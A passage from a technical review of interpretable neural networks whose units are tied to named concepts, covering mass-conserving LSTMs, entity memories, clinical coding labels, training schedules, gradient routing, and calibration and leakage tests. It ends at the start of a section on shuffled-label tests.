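Some hidden quantities obey a physical law. Rain that falls on a river's catchment may spend months there as snow, soil moisture or groundwater, but it cannot disappear. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, built this into a mass-conserving LSTM, whose memory cells hold amounts of a conserved quantity. One input, $x_t$, is the new amount, such as the day's rainfall. Other inputs, such as temperature, influence the gates but add nothing to the cells:

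$$m_t = R_t c_{t-1} + i_t x_t$$

$$c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot m_t$$

The entries of the input gate $i_t$ sum to 1 and divide the new rain among the cells. The matrix $R_t$ moves water between cells. Each of its columns sums to 1 and shows where the water in one cell goes. The output gate $o_t$ sets the share of each cell's water that leaves the catchment.

Take two cells that hold 10 mm and 20 mm of water. A tenth of the first cell's water moves to the second. Then 5 mm of rain falls, 80% of it into the first cell. Finally, half of the second cell's water runs off:

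| | First cell | Second cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| After the transfer | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| After the rain | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Runoff | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| At the end | 13 | 11 | 24 |

The conservation theorem states that the books balance in this way over any number of steps:

$$\sum_k c_k^{\tau} = \sum_k c_k^0 + \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} x_t - \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \sum_k h_k^t$$

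The proof follows the rows of the table. Transfers leave the total unchanged because each column of $R_t$ sums to 1. The rain adds exactly $x_t$ because the entries of $i_t$ sum to 1. All the water then either stays or leaves because the shares $1 - o_t$ and $o_t$ sum to 1. So if the balance holds up to one day, it also holds up to the next. These sums don't depend on training, so even a network with random weights conserves water.

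Conservation removes some of the ambiguity of ordinary hidden units. A cell's content is an amount in millimetres, so its sign and scale are fixed. But the theorem concerns only the total. In the example, if we call the first cell snow and the second soil, swapping the cells and their matching weights makes the second cell snow without changing the river flow. Training may also spread the snow over several cells or mix snow and soil in one. Hoedt and colleagues had to add up four cells to get a curve that followed the output of a separate snow model. A cell can also hold water indefinitely, and the network may use such a cell for water that has evaporated, in which case a large total would not mean that the catchment is wet.

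Hoedt and colleagues suggest a remedy: if measurements of one store exist, such as soil moisture or groundwater, they could force a particular cell to represent it. They did not test this. One way to do it would be to add a term to the loss for each day with a measurement $s_t$:

$$L = L_{\text{flow}} + \lambda \sum_{t} (c_k^t - s_t)^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the measurements constrain cell $k$. Conservation would help on days without a measurement, since the cell can gain only water that falls as rain or comes from another cell. The measurement must cover the same water as the cell. A product that reports moisture in the top 10 cm of soil, for example, does not measure all the water in the ground.

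Supplying measured soil moisture as an input does not make any cell represent it. In *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM*, Paredes Quiñones, Zortea and Martins (2021) passed rainfall and soil moisture through a small neural network and fed its output into the cells as the conserved quantity. The model still conserves this quantity, but because the small network computes it, a cell's value need not correspond to millimetres of rain.

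A mass-conserving cell suits systems where people can measure what enters and leaves but not where it is in between. Hoedt and colleagues also applied it to vehicles in a city and to the energy of a pendulum. In medicine, it might be used to model a patient's fluid balance. Beliefs about diagnoses are not conserved, since one test result can raise several at once.

### A whole vector for each named thing

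In all these designs, a named quantity is a single number. That is too little for a character in a story, who has a location, possessions and companions. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, gave each entity a vector $h_j$ for its current state and a second vector, the key $w_j$, which stays fixed while the network reads. When a new sentence arrives as a vector $s_t$, each entity is updated separately:

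$$g_j = \sigma(s_t \cdot h_j + s_t \cdot w_j)$$

$$\tilde{h}_j = \phi(U h_j + V w_j + W s_t)$$

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + g_j \tilde{h}_j$$

The function $\phi$ is a simple nonlinearity or leaves its input unchanged. The network then rescales $h_j$ to length 1, which makes old information fade as new information arrives. All entities share the matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$, and the update for one entity does not use any other entity's vector.

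In the version with *tied keys*, the designer names a vector "Mary" by setting its key $w_j$ equal to the word vector for "Mary", so a sentence that contains "Mary" tends to open that vector's gate. The other term in the gate handles indirect mentions. If the ball's vector already records that Mary is carrying the ball, the sentence "Mary went to the garden" can open the ball's gate too, although it does not contain "ball". The gate has no constant term, so a total score of 0 leaves it half open, and training has to push the scores of unrelated entities well below zero to keep their vectors unchanged.

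After one trained network had processed a twelve-sentence story, Henaff and colleagues found the word closest to each entity's vector. For all four people and both objects, that word was the correct location. The vectors for places were less useful, and the bedroom's closest word was "hallway". The training questions were only about where objects were, such as "where is the milk?". To answer them, the network has to track the people who carry the objects, but it never has to list who or what is in a room. A key therefore determines which entity a vector describes, while the training questions influence what the vector records about it. The individual numbers inside the vector have no names, so a user needs a further step to read them.

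Tying the keys raised the average error over 20 question-answering tasks from 10.9% to 13.7% in a version with a simple sentence encoding. Almost all of the increase came from two tasks. On one of them the error rose from 0 to 46.5%, but results on this task vary greatly. When Henaff and colleagues trained the network on all tasks together, the average error on this task was 53% even without tied keys. The evidence that tying the keys generally increases error is therefore weak.

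Their networks had between 5 and 20 entities, each represented by a vector of 20 to 100 numbers. Even with 20 numbers per vector, the 5,000 codes in the hospital data would need 100,000 numbers. Entity vectors make more sense for a short list of things with many changing properties, such as the drugs a patient takes, each with a dose, a start date and side effects.

*Dynamic Key-Value Memory Networks for Knowledge Tracing* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar memory with unnamed slots for knowledge tracing, the task of estimating what a student knows from a series of exercises. Each slot pairs a vector that changes with a key that is learned in training and then fixed. Each exercise updates the slots whose keys match it. After training, Zhang, Shi and colleagues grouped the exercises by their strongest slot and looked for a common theme. One group contained the ordering of fractions,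 integers, decimals and real numbers, which they described as elementary arithmetic. On simulated students with five known skills, a five-slot memory recovered the skills perfectly. The real data had no correct grouping to compare with, and a teacher who wants to follow a particular skill cannot be sure that it will get a slot.

Bayesian knowledge tracing, an older method described in *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), keeps one probability for each skill in a predefined list and updates it with Bayes' rule. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of knowing a skill, students who know it slip 10% of the time, and those who don't know it guess correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the probability to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. If there is also a 10% chance of learning the skill during the exercise, the probability rises to 77.5%. The formula determines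 what the number means, provided someone has assigned every exercise to the right skill. The basic method treats skills as independent, so progress in addition does not change the estimate for multiplication.

| Design | Fixed by design | Labels needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue belief tracker | The probabilities of a slot's values sum to 1 | Correct value after every turn | It misses rephrasings; beliefs drift without new evidence |
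| Semantically conditioned LSTM | Each fact starts at 1 or 0 and can only fall | Sentences paired with the facts they state | A fact falls at the wrong word and cannot recover |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | The total amount and its units | Measured inflow and outflow, plus a measured store to name a cell | Stores swap, split or mix; a cell collects water that has really left |
| Entity network with tied keys | The entity that each vector describes | Answers to questions about the text | The vector omits facts that no training question needs |
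| Key-value memory for knowledge tracing | The number of slots | Right and wrong answers | No slot matches the skill of interest |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | One probability per listed skill | Right and wrong answers, and the skill for each exercise | Exercises have the wrong skill; related skills do not inform each other |

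## Choosing labels and training a unit to keep its meaning

A unit's update rule limits what it can store, but the training labels determine which concept it represents. The designer has to choose concepts that the network can learn from the available labels. Training must then make each unit represent its concept throughout the text, not just at the last word.

### Choosing the concepts

A concept needs a definition that different people would apply in the same way, and the network must be able to infer the concept from the input. "Atrial fibrillation" in a discharge summary meets both conditions. "Frail" doesn't meet the first unless the designer specifies a frailty scale.

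It can be hard to guess in advance whether the input contains enough information to predict a label. In *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lipton, Elkan and colleagues (2015) trained LSTMs to recognize 128 diagnoses in 10,401 stays at a children's intensive care unit. The inputs were 13 measurements, such as heart rate, blood glucose and urine output. Given one child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and one child without it, the best network gave the first child the higher score 99.7% of the time. This is unsurprising, because blood glucose and acidity were among the inputs. The figure for unspecified thyroid disorders was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A doctor would learn very little from a grounded unit for thyroid disorders in this setting.

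The network also did well on scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, although none of the inputs describes the spine. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the network detected the breathing problems that scoliosis often causes. If so, a unit named "scoliosis" would follow the child's breathing, and it could miss a child whose spine is curved but who breathes normally.

Each concept also needs enough examples. Lipton and colleagues started with 429 diagnoses and kept the 128 that occurred more than 50 times. If a concept is too rare, the designer can tie the unit to a broader one. For the older of their two hospital collections, Vani and colleagues added the parent categories of each code in the official classification, which gave 7,042 labels and an average of 36.7 per note. A parent category such as heart rhythm disorders includes the examples of every code below it.

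### What labels cost

An *end label* says whether a concept holds for the whole sequence, and a *step label* says whether it holds at one step. The table lists the usual sources of labels, with the cheapest first:

| Source | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End labels in existing records | Billing codes for a hospital stay | Almost none | They do not show when the evidence appeared |
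| Measured quantities | Hourly blood pressure | Low if someone already records them | Gaps, which are rarely random |
| Step labels made by a rule | Whether a sentence has yet to mention a phone number | Writing and checking the rule | The labels repeat the rule's mistakes |
| Step labels made by hand | Phrases that an expert marks as evidence | Many hours of expert time | Few examples |

Measured quantities are convenient labels because they give a value at many steps without anyone reading a text. But Lipton and colleagues point out that clinicians often skip measurements they expect to be normal, so the recorded values over-represent abnormal cases. Also, if the network receives the current blood pressure as input, a blood pressure unit can simply copy it. A more useful target would be a value the network has to infer, such as the next hour's reading.

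Lipton and colleagues filled some gaps in the inputs by copying later measurements backwards. They considered this acceptable for classifying a complete stay but not for forecasting. It would also make a unit's trace misleading, because the unit could respond to a measurement before it was taken.

Hand-made labels are the most informative and by far the most expensive. *MDACE* (Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is a set of hospital notes in which professional coders marked the text that supports each code. One team marked only enough to justify the code, while another marked all the evidence. According to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a later study of these notes, the first team made 11.3 marks per document and the second 31.4. Most marks cover only about two words. Marking all the evidence takes longer, so the second team finished only 52 of the 302 hospital stays.

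Step labels require annotations that mark every mention of the concept. A simple way to derive the labels is to assign 0 to every word before the first marked phrase and 1 to every word from that phrase onwards. If a note mentions atrial fibrillation at words 200 and 900 and the coder marks only the second mention, the 700 words in between are labeled 0 instead of 1, and training would penalize the unit for rising at the first mention.

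### What a billing code teaches

Vani and colleagues trained their network with only end labels. The labels were billing codes, which people at the hospital had chosen from very long lists after reading the patient's records. Vani and colleagues note that the length of these lists and differences in judgement lead to significant errors.

In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) estimated how many codes are missing from MIMIC-III, the newer of the two collections. They used a program to find diagnoses in the list included in most discharge summaries, and compared them with the assigned codes. For the ten most frequent codes, up to 35% of occurrences appeared to be missing. For hypertension the figure was 16%, or about 3,300 cases. Two reviewers judged 88% of a sample of the program's additional codes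 to be correct, so the program's mistakes explain part of the gap. Still, when the coders for *MDACE* coded their notes afresh, less than half of the codes overlapped with the original ones.

Coding rules cause some omissions. Searle and colleagues explain that a coder may not infer a diagnosis that nobody has written down, even if a test result clearly points to it. A diagnosis that a doctor calls "possible" does not count either. A unit trained on these codes therefore estimates whether a coder would assign the code, not whether the patient is ill. If blood tests show failing kidneys but no doctor names the condition, the correct output under the unit's labels is low, and a clinician would find that reassuring.

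Missing codes also limit how confident a unit can become. Suppose coders omit hypertension from one in six notes that clearly document it, and nothing in the text shows which notes these are. The usual loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency of the label, so the unit should settle at five in six, or 83%, even for a note that mentions "severe hypertension" three times. More training data would not change this, so the designer needs better labels or a different name for the unit.

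Better labels are expensive. Searle and colleagues estimated that two coders would need about 115 weeks and $316,000 to recode all 52,726 admissions if each of them read every note. The recoding would provide only end labels.

### Why a loss on the last step is not enough

Even perfect end labels leave a more basic problem. For a note with labels $y_l$, which are 1 for the codes that apply and 0 for the others, the binary cross-entropy is

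$$L = -\sum_{l} \left[\, y_l \ln \tilde{y}_l + (1-y_l)\ln(1-\tilde{y}_l) \,\right]$$

The first term penalizes a low probability for a code that applies, and the second penalizes a high probability for a code that does not. Vani and colleagues print only the first term in their equation, which would give a perfect score to a network that predicts every code for every patient. They call their loss binary cross-entropy, so the loss they used probably includes the second term.

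The readout formula uses only the grounded unit's value after the last word, so the loss does not directly constrain the unit's earlier values. Suppose every discharge summary ends with the heading "Followup instructions". A network could collect all the evidence for atrial fibrillation in its control units, keep the atrial fibrillation unit at 0 for 1,700 words, and copy the answer into it at the heading. The final prediction could be excellent, but the unit's trace would stay flat until it jumped at an irrelevant word.

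Training won't necessarily produce such a network, because the unit is a convenient place to store evidence about its own concept and the gates make that evidence easy to retain. But the loss alone does not prevent the flat trace, so the designer has to add something that gives the unit's earlier values a meaning.

### Training on longer and longer texts

Vani and colleagues cut the notes short during training. In the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the network read at most the first 50 words of each note and had to predict the codes for the complete stay. They then multiplied the limit by 1.35 after every epoch:

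$$\text{limit in epoch } n = 50 \times 1.35^{\,n-1}$$

The limit is about 166 words in the fifth epoch, 745 in the tenth and 1,832 in the thirteenth, when a note of average length first fits. It is about 3,340 words in the fifteenth epoch and about 4,510 in the sixteenth, which exceeds the 4,000-word cap for the older collection. From then on, the network reads every note up to that cap.

This addresses the flat trace. A network that formed its estimate only at the final heading would do badly on a note that stops at word 166, so the unit has to hold a usable estimate much earlier.

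The choice of label also determines what the unit estimates. If even the first 50 words are labelled with the final code for the whole stay, the unit learns to forecast that code from the text so far. When a note opens with an 85-year-old patient who has had a stroke, the forecast for atrial fibrillation may be well above the base rate before any mention of the heart. The output of a unit trained on marked evidence would stay low until the first relevant phrase. Either behaviour can be useful, but a doctor has to know which one the trace shows.

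A weakness of the schedule is that training never returns to the shorter texts. Vani and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the network can refine its predictions as it sees more of the note. But once the limit has passed the length of a note, the loss again depends only on the unit's value after the last word, so the early values could slowly lose their meaning while the final predictions keep improving. Although the later epochs do not push the network towards this, they do not prevent it.

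A simple test would be to save a copy of the network after every epoch and measure each copy's loss on the first 50 words of the same held-out notes. If this loss falls in the early epochs and rises later, the unit's meaning has drifted. The calibration tests on partial texts in the next section would then show whether the finished network's probabilities early in a text are still correct. To prevent drift, a designer could include some short texts in every epoch or cut each note at a random word throughout training.

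Vani and colleagues report that networks trained without the growing limit took much longer to train and performed worse. The schedule also helped ordinary GRUs, so the researchers used it for the GRUs in their comparisons. The improvement shows that the schedule makes long texts easier to learn, but it is not evidence that grounded units keep their meaning.

### A loss at every step

Another solution is to calculate the loss at every step and repeat the end label each time. Lipton and colleagues call this target replication. If $\ell_t$ is the binary cross-entropy of the prediction at step $t$, the total loss is

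$$L = \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_T$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the intermediate steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a stay of 100 hours, each of the first 99 hours has a weight of 0.005 and the last has 0.505.

This is closely related to cutting texts short. For a one-way network, the average of $\ell_t$ over all steps equals the expected loss when the sequence is cut at a random step. One pass through the sequence therefore has the same effect as training on every possible opening, and this continues throughout training. The equivalence does not hold for the bidirectional grounded network, which also uses later words. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016), a follow-up study, similarly justifies the method by the need for early-warning systems to predict accurately before the sequence is complete.

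With target replication, the chance that the LSTM scored a correct pair of child and diagnosis above an incorrect pair rose from 83.8% to 85.6%. Lipton and colleagues also plotted the hourly predictions for several patients and found that the networks with target replication reached the correct diagnosis sooner. They call this analysis preliminary and informal. It covers only patients whose final diagnosis the networks got right, so it doesn't measure how often the networks raised early false alarms, and a network that predicted every diagnosis in the first hour would also appear to do well.

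They also tried giving later steps more weight, which had helped in other tasks, but here it gave worse results on four of five measures. They suggest this is because a child with asthma often arrives severely ill and then improves with treatment, so the clearest evidence comes early.

A repeated end label can be wrong at earlier time steps. Acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, may not appear until 24 to 48 hours after the injury that causes it. If a child develops it on the second day, the label is still 1 in the first hour. The unit can learn from such labels to forecast the disease, but not to identify when it begins. A user who wants to know whether the child currently has the condition needs true step labels, which include the time of onset.

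### Step labels from a rule

*Conditional Generation and Snapshot Learning in Neural Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) produced step labels without annotators. Its system answers people who are looking for a restaurant in Cambridge. At each turn, the system combines the user's request, its estimate of what the user wants and the results of a database search into a conditioning vector. An LSTM uses this vector to write the reply word by word, with placeholders for details such as the restaurant's address. The system then replaces the placeholders with the actual values.

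In snapshot learning, some units of the conditioning vector get labels of their own. A label for a placeholder is 1 as long as the placeholder is still to come in the reply, and 0 once the LSTM has written it. During training the complete reply is known, so a program can make these labels by searching for the placeholder. For the reply "It is at *address* and the number is *phone*", they would be:

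| Next part of the reply | Address still to come | Phone number still to come |
|---|---|---|
| It is at | 1 | 1 |
| *address* | 1 | 1 |
| and the number is | 0 | 1 |
| *phone* | 0 | 1 |
| End of the reply | 0 | 0 |

Another label records whether the system has offered a restaurant. It changes to 1 after the placeholder for a restaurant's name appears in the dialogue and stays 1 for all later turns. The semantically conditioned LSTM had no step labels like these.

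The units of the conditioning vector lie between −1 and 1, while the labels are 0 or 1. Wen and colleagues add 1 to each unit and divide by 2, which is how the grounded network's readout begins. They then add the error on these values to the usual loss for predicting words:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{t}\sum_{j} H\left(s_t^j,\ \frac{\hat{m}_t^j + 1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{m}_t^j$ contains the supervised units at word $j$ of turn $t$, $s_t^j$ contains their labels, and $H$ is the binary cross-entropy averaged over these units. The constant $\lambda$ was 1 in all the experiments.

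The data consisted of 676 dialogues with about 2,750 turns. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of feeding the conditioning vector into the LSTM. In the basic version, the vector is an extra input to the gates and the candidate. In the memory version, a separate gate adds it to the memory cell. In the hybrid version, the gate adds it to the LSTM's output. They also tested versions with attention, which recalculates the vector at every word. Without attention, the vector stays the same throughout a reply, so they kept its labels constant within each turn.

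A dialogue counted as a success if the system offered a suitable restaurant and answered all the user's questions. Slot matching is the percentage of placeholders in the generated reply that also occur in the human one. Each figure is an average over ten networks:

| Version | Success without snapshots | Success with snapshots | Slot matching without | Slot matching with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, full beliefs | 72.6% | 74.5% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
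| Basic, summarized beliefs | 74.5% | 76.5% | 57.4% | 61.2% |
| Memory | 75.5% | 77.5% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| Hybrid | 76.1% | 79.2% | 52.4% | 60.6% |
| Basic with attention | 79.4% | 78.2% | 60.6% | 60.2% |
| Memory with attention | 76.5% | 80.2% | 57.4% | 61.0% |
| Hybrid with attention | 79.0% | 81.8% | 56.2% | 60.5% |

The extra labels improved six of the seven versions, which is good evidence that they usually help. The basic version with attention got worse on both measures, which contradicts the abstract's claim of consistent improvements whatever the architecture. The size of the effect is less certain because the test set had about 135 dialogues, so a gain of 2 percentage points is fewer than three dialogues per network.

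These results concern the quality of the replies. To show what the supervised units do, Wen and colleagues plotted the units' values for example replies. When the LSTM wrote the address, the value of the address unit fell and another unit's rose. The unit for an offer was high only when the system had offered a restaurant. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the units matched their labels across the test set.

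The supervised units are also not strictly grounded units, because they are part of the conditioning vector rather than the LSTM's memory. The LSTM receives them as input and could store the same information in its hidden state. The other units in the conditioning vector have no labels and could act as a side channel. A designer could apply the same loss directly to grounded units in a GRU, where the labelled value would also be the one the network carries forward.

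For hospital notes, the difficult part would be writing the rule that assigns the labels. Placeholders are easy to find because the designers inserted them. A program that searches a note for "atrial fibrillation" would also label "no evidence of atrial fibrillation" as positive, and a network that learned its labels perfectly would repeat the mistake.

### Limiting what each example can change

The methods so far change the texts or the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead restrict which parts of a network can learn from which examples. In ordinary training, the error from each example flows backwards to every weight that contributed to the prediction. Gradient routing blocks part of this flow with a mask $m$, which the designer applies to a layer's values $a$:

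$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a)$$

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but lets no error flow back through it. The two terms add up to $a$, so the prediction stays the same, but the returning error is multiplied by the mask $m$. A value of 1 lets the error through and 0 blocks it. Because the mask can differ from one word to the next, the designer can send everything the network learns from certain words to one place.

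In their most relevant experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to give one number in a language model a meaning. They trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on educational web pages. Each layer of a transformer reads from and writes to a shared vector, whose entries normally have no names. Whenever the next word was "California", the mask blocked the error for every entry except the first in layers 6 to 18. In those layers, training on these positions could change only the weights that write to the first entry.

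After training, this entry matched the output weights for "California" more closely than those for any other word in the vocabulary. "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida" also ranked near the top, although the masks had not applied to them. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related words *absorption*. They attribute it to the reserved entry becoming useful for related words too, which reduces the error on those words and leaves the network with less need to learn the same feature elsewhere. Absorption helps when the labels miss many examples, as billing codes do, but it makes the unit's name less exact. For example, an atrial fibrillation unit might also respond to other rhythm disorders.

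The method used in this experiment also allows leakage, because the masks determined where the network learned about California but did not stop any other word from changing the first entry.

In a smaller but more direct test of the separation, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first half and 5 to 9 to the second. They then trained a second network to redraw every digit from the second half alone. Its average error was 0.08 for 5 to 9 and 0.32 for 0 to 4. This clean split required a strong penalty on the size of the 32 numbers. They also split the compressed code into ten parts, one for each digit. However, they suspect that simple attempts to give large numbers of concepts their own regions would lead to high training loss, which is a serious concern for a list of 5,000 medical codes.

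Later work has made the separation stricter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the updates to the weights. They also switch off the reserved part whenever the network reads a text known to be unrelated, so that the text neither uses nor changes that part. In one test, they reserved a small part of a model for Spanish while training it on English and Spanish stories, then deleted that part. When some Spanish stories were unlabelled, this removed more Spanish than leaving the labelled ones out of training. Less Spanish ended up outside the reserved part as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In a larger test on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended routing to reinforcement learning, with imperfect labels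 and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Most of this research reserves a part of the network in order to delete it, whereas a grounded unit has to stay and be readable. Removing a part may erase Spanish even if no number in that part rises with the evidence for Spanish. None of these experiments used a recurrent network. About 16 codes apply to a hospital note at once, so a single mask for the whole note could not send the evidence for each code to its own unit. The designer would have to set the masks word by word, which again requires step labels.

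## Testing whether a unit means what its name says

Careful training makes it more likely that a grounded unit keeps its meaning, but doesn't guarantee it. Anyone deciding whether to accept a finished network should test it on notes that weren't used in training. The tests should check whether the unit's probabilities are right partway through a text, what other information the unit carries, and how the rest of the model responds when someone changes the unit. A network can do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

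### Calibration on partial texts

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. To test this partway through a text, the tester cuts every note at the same point, say after 200 words, and converts the unit's value into a probability with the readout formula. The concept should hold in about 70% of the notes for which the model gives a probability of about 0.7.

The following figures for atrial fibrillation in 1,000 notes are invented:

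| Predicted probability | Notes | Average prediction | Notes with the diagnosis | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 8% | 54 | 9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 30% | 48 | 32% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 50% | 46 | 46% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 70% | 52 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 90% | 33 | 66% |

This network is overconfident. When it predicts a probability of about 70%, the diagnosis is correct in only 52% of cases. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the true rate were 70%, a sample of 100 notes would usually give a share between 61% and 79%. The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between predicted and actual rates across groups, weighted by the number of notes in each. It is only 4.3 points here because most notes are in the lowest group, where the predictions are good. A doctor is more likely to act on the high predictions,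 so the tester should look at the whole table.

The tester should repeat the test at other lengths, such as 50 words, 800 words and the complete note. If the probabilities are right at the end but wrong at 200 words, the trace is misleading even though the final diagnosis is sound. *Temperature scaling* multiplies all the log-odds by one constant, which the designer fits on separate notes. This can correct general overconfidence, but not overconfidence that occurs early in a note and disappears by the end.

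When testing a unit on a shortened note, the tester should use the same kind of label the unit was trained on. That is the final billing code for a unit that forecasts the code, or the label at word 200 for a unit that learned from step labels. With the wrong label, a good unit would appear badly calibrated.

A calibrated unit can still be useless, since a network that gives every patient the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Accuracy can also mislead, because always answering "no" is 99.7% accurate for a code that applies to 0.3% of notes. The tester should also measure how often the unit scores a note with the concept above a note without it, as Lipton and colleagues did. Debole, Passerini and colleagues prefer this measure to accuracy in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) because it remains informative for rare concepts.

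Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares several models that predict named concepts from images. On one set of small photographs, a standard model and Park's own model had concept accuracies of 85.4% and 86.5%, but average calibration errors of 5.0 and 1.0 points, respectively. The models saw complete images, so the study did not test predictions from partial input, such as a half-read note.

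### Measuring what else a unit carries

A unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry other information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained pairs of concept bottleneck models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, both models got practically every concept and every final answer right on images of simple shapes. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model did as well as the true concepts allow, while the other fell 67 percentage points short because it had relied on extra information in the exact values of its concept units.

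Parisini and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage. In *concept-task leakage*, a unit contains more information about the final decision than the true value of its concept does. In *inter-concept leakage*, two units contain more information about each other than the true values of their concepts do.

Both definitions use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

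$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

The entropy $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. $H(A \mid B)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $B$ is known. If $c_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{c}_i$ the unit's value and $y$ the correct decision, the two leakage scores are

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

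$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ N(\hat{c}_i;\hat{c}_j) - N(c_i;c_j)\right)$$

Here $N(A;B)$ is $I(A;B)$ divided by $\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}$. Dividing by entropies puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative difference counts as zero because it means the unit predicts its concept poorly, not that it leaks.

The following example adapts a test case from the same study. A hospital refers a patient to a cardiologist if the patient has atrial fibrillation, heart failure or both. Each diagnosis affects half the patients, independently of the other, so all four rows are equally common:

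| Atrial fibrillation | Heart failure | Referral | Output of the atrial fibrillation unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit is right every time. Three quarters of the patients need a referral, so $H(y)$ is 0.811 bits. The true atrial fibrillation status determines whether a referral is needed for half the patients and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for each of the others, an average of 0.5 bits. It therefore provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about referral. The unit's output determines whether a referral is needed for every patient, so it provides all 0.811 bits. The concept-task leakage is (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811, or 0.62.

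The two diagnoses are independent, so their true values share no information. But when the atrial fibrillation unit outputs 0.1 or 0.3, its output reveals whether the patient has heart failure. This removes 1 bit of uncertainty for half the patients, or 0.5 bits on average. The unit's three possible outputs have an entropy of 1.5 bits. If the heart failure unit outputs only its own diagnosis, it has an entropy of 1 bit, and the inter-concept leakage is 0.5 / √1.5, or 0.41.

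Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different measure:

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the decision from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts together with the model's values. If the second classifier has a lower loss on new data, the model's values contain information about the decision that the true concepts don't. Both classifiers must be calibrated, since the estimate is the difference between their losses. The true difference can't be negative in theory, so a negative estimate is unreliable. In their simulations, negative estimates occurred only with the smallest datasets.

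In the referral example, this measure is zero because the two true diagnoses already determine the decision, leaving the units nothing to add. The measure detects information from outside the list of concepts but misses information about one listed concept that has moved into another concept's unit. A doctor who wants to read the atrial fibrillation unit on its own therefore also needs the scores of Parisini and colleagues.

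The diagnoses are the final outputs in Vani and colleagues' network, so inter-concept leakage is the main concern. Concept-task leakage becomes relevant if someone adds a further decision, such as whether to refer the patient. The 5,000 units form about 12.5 million pairs, so it makes sense to start with the units for rare diagnoses, which have the most room to store other information, and with pairs that clinicians would expect to be unrelated. Even checking every pair could miss information spread thinly over many units. The control units could recombine this information because they read all of those units.

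Debole and colleagues propose a check that tests the whole set of units without comparing them in pairs. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the decision, then train a simple classifier to predict the decision from only the least relevant ones. If the classifier does better with the model's values than with the true values, the units are leaking. In their image models, concepts that the model predicted accurately often scored poorly on such measures of quality.

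The leakage scores are useful but imprecise predictors of how much accuracy a model loses when someone corrects its concepts. Across eight test settings, Parisini and colleagues found that this loss had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with concept-task leakage and 0.41 to 0.86 with inter-concept leakage. Removing relevant concepts from the list raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, so a model that tracks only a few diagnoses may leak more. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Almost all of this evidence comes from images and simulated data, and none of it from recurrent networks.

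### Scrambled labels and rounded answers

Two other tests need no estimate of mutual information. In the shuffled-label test, which Park uses, the researcher randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training examples, leaves the labels for the final decision correct, and retrains the model. The concept labels are then meaningless, so a model that can decide only from the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance.

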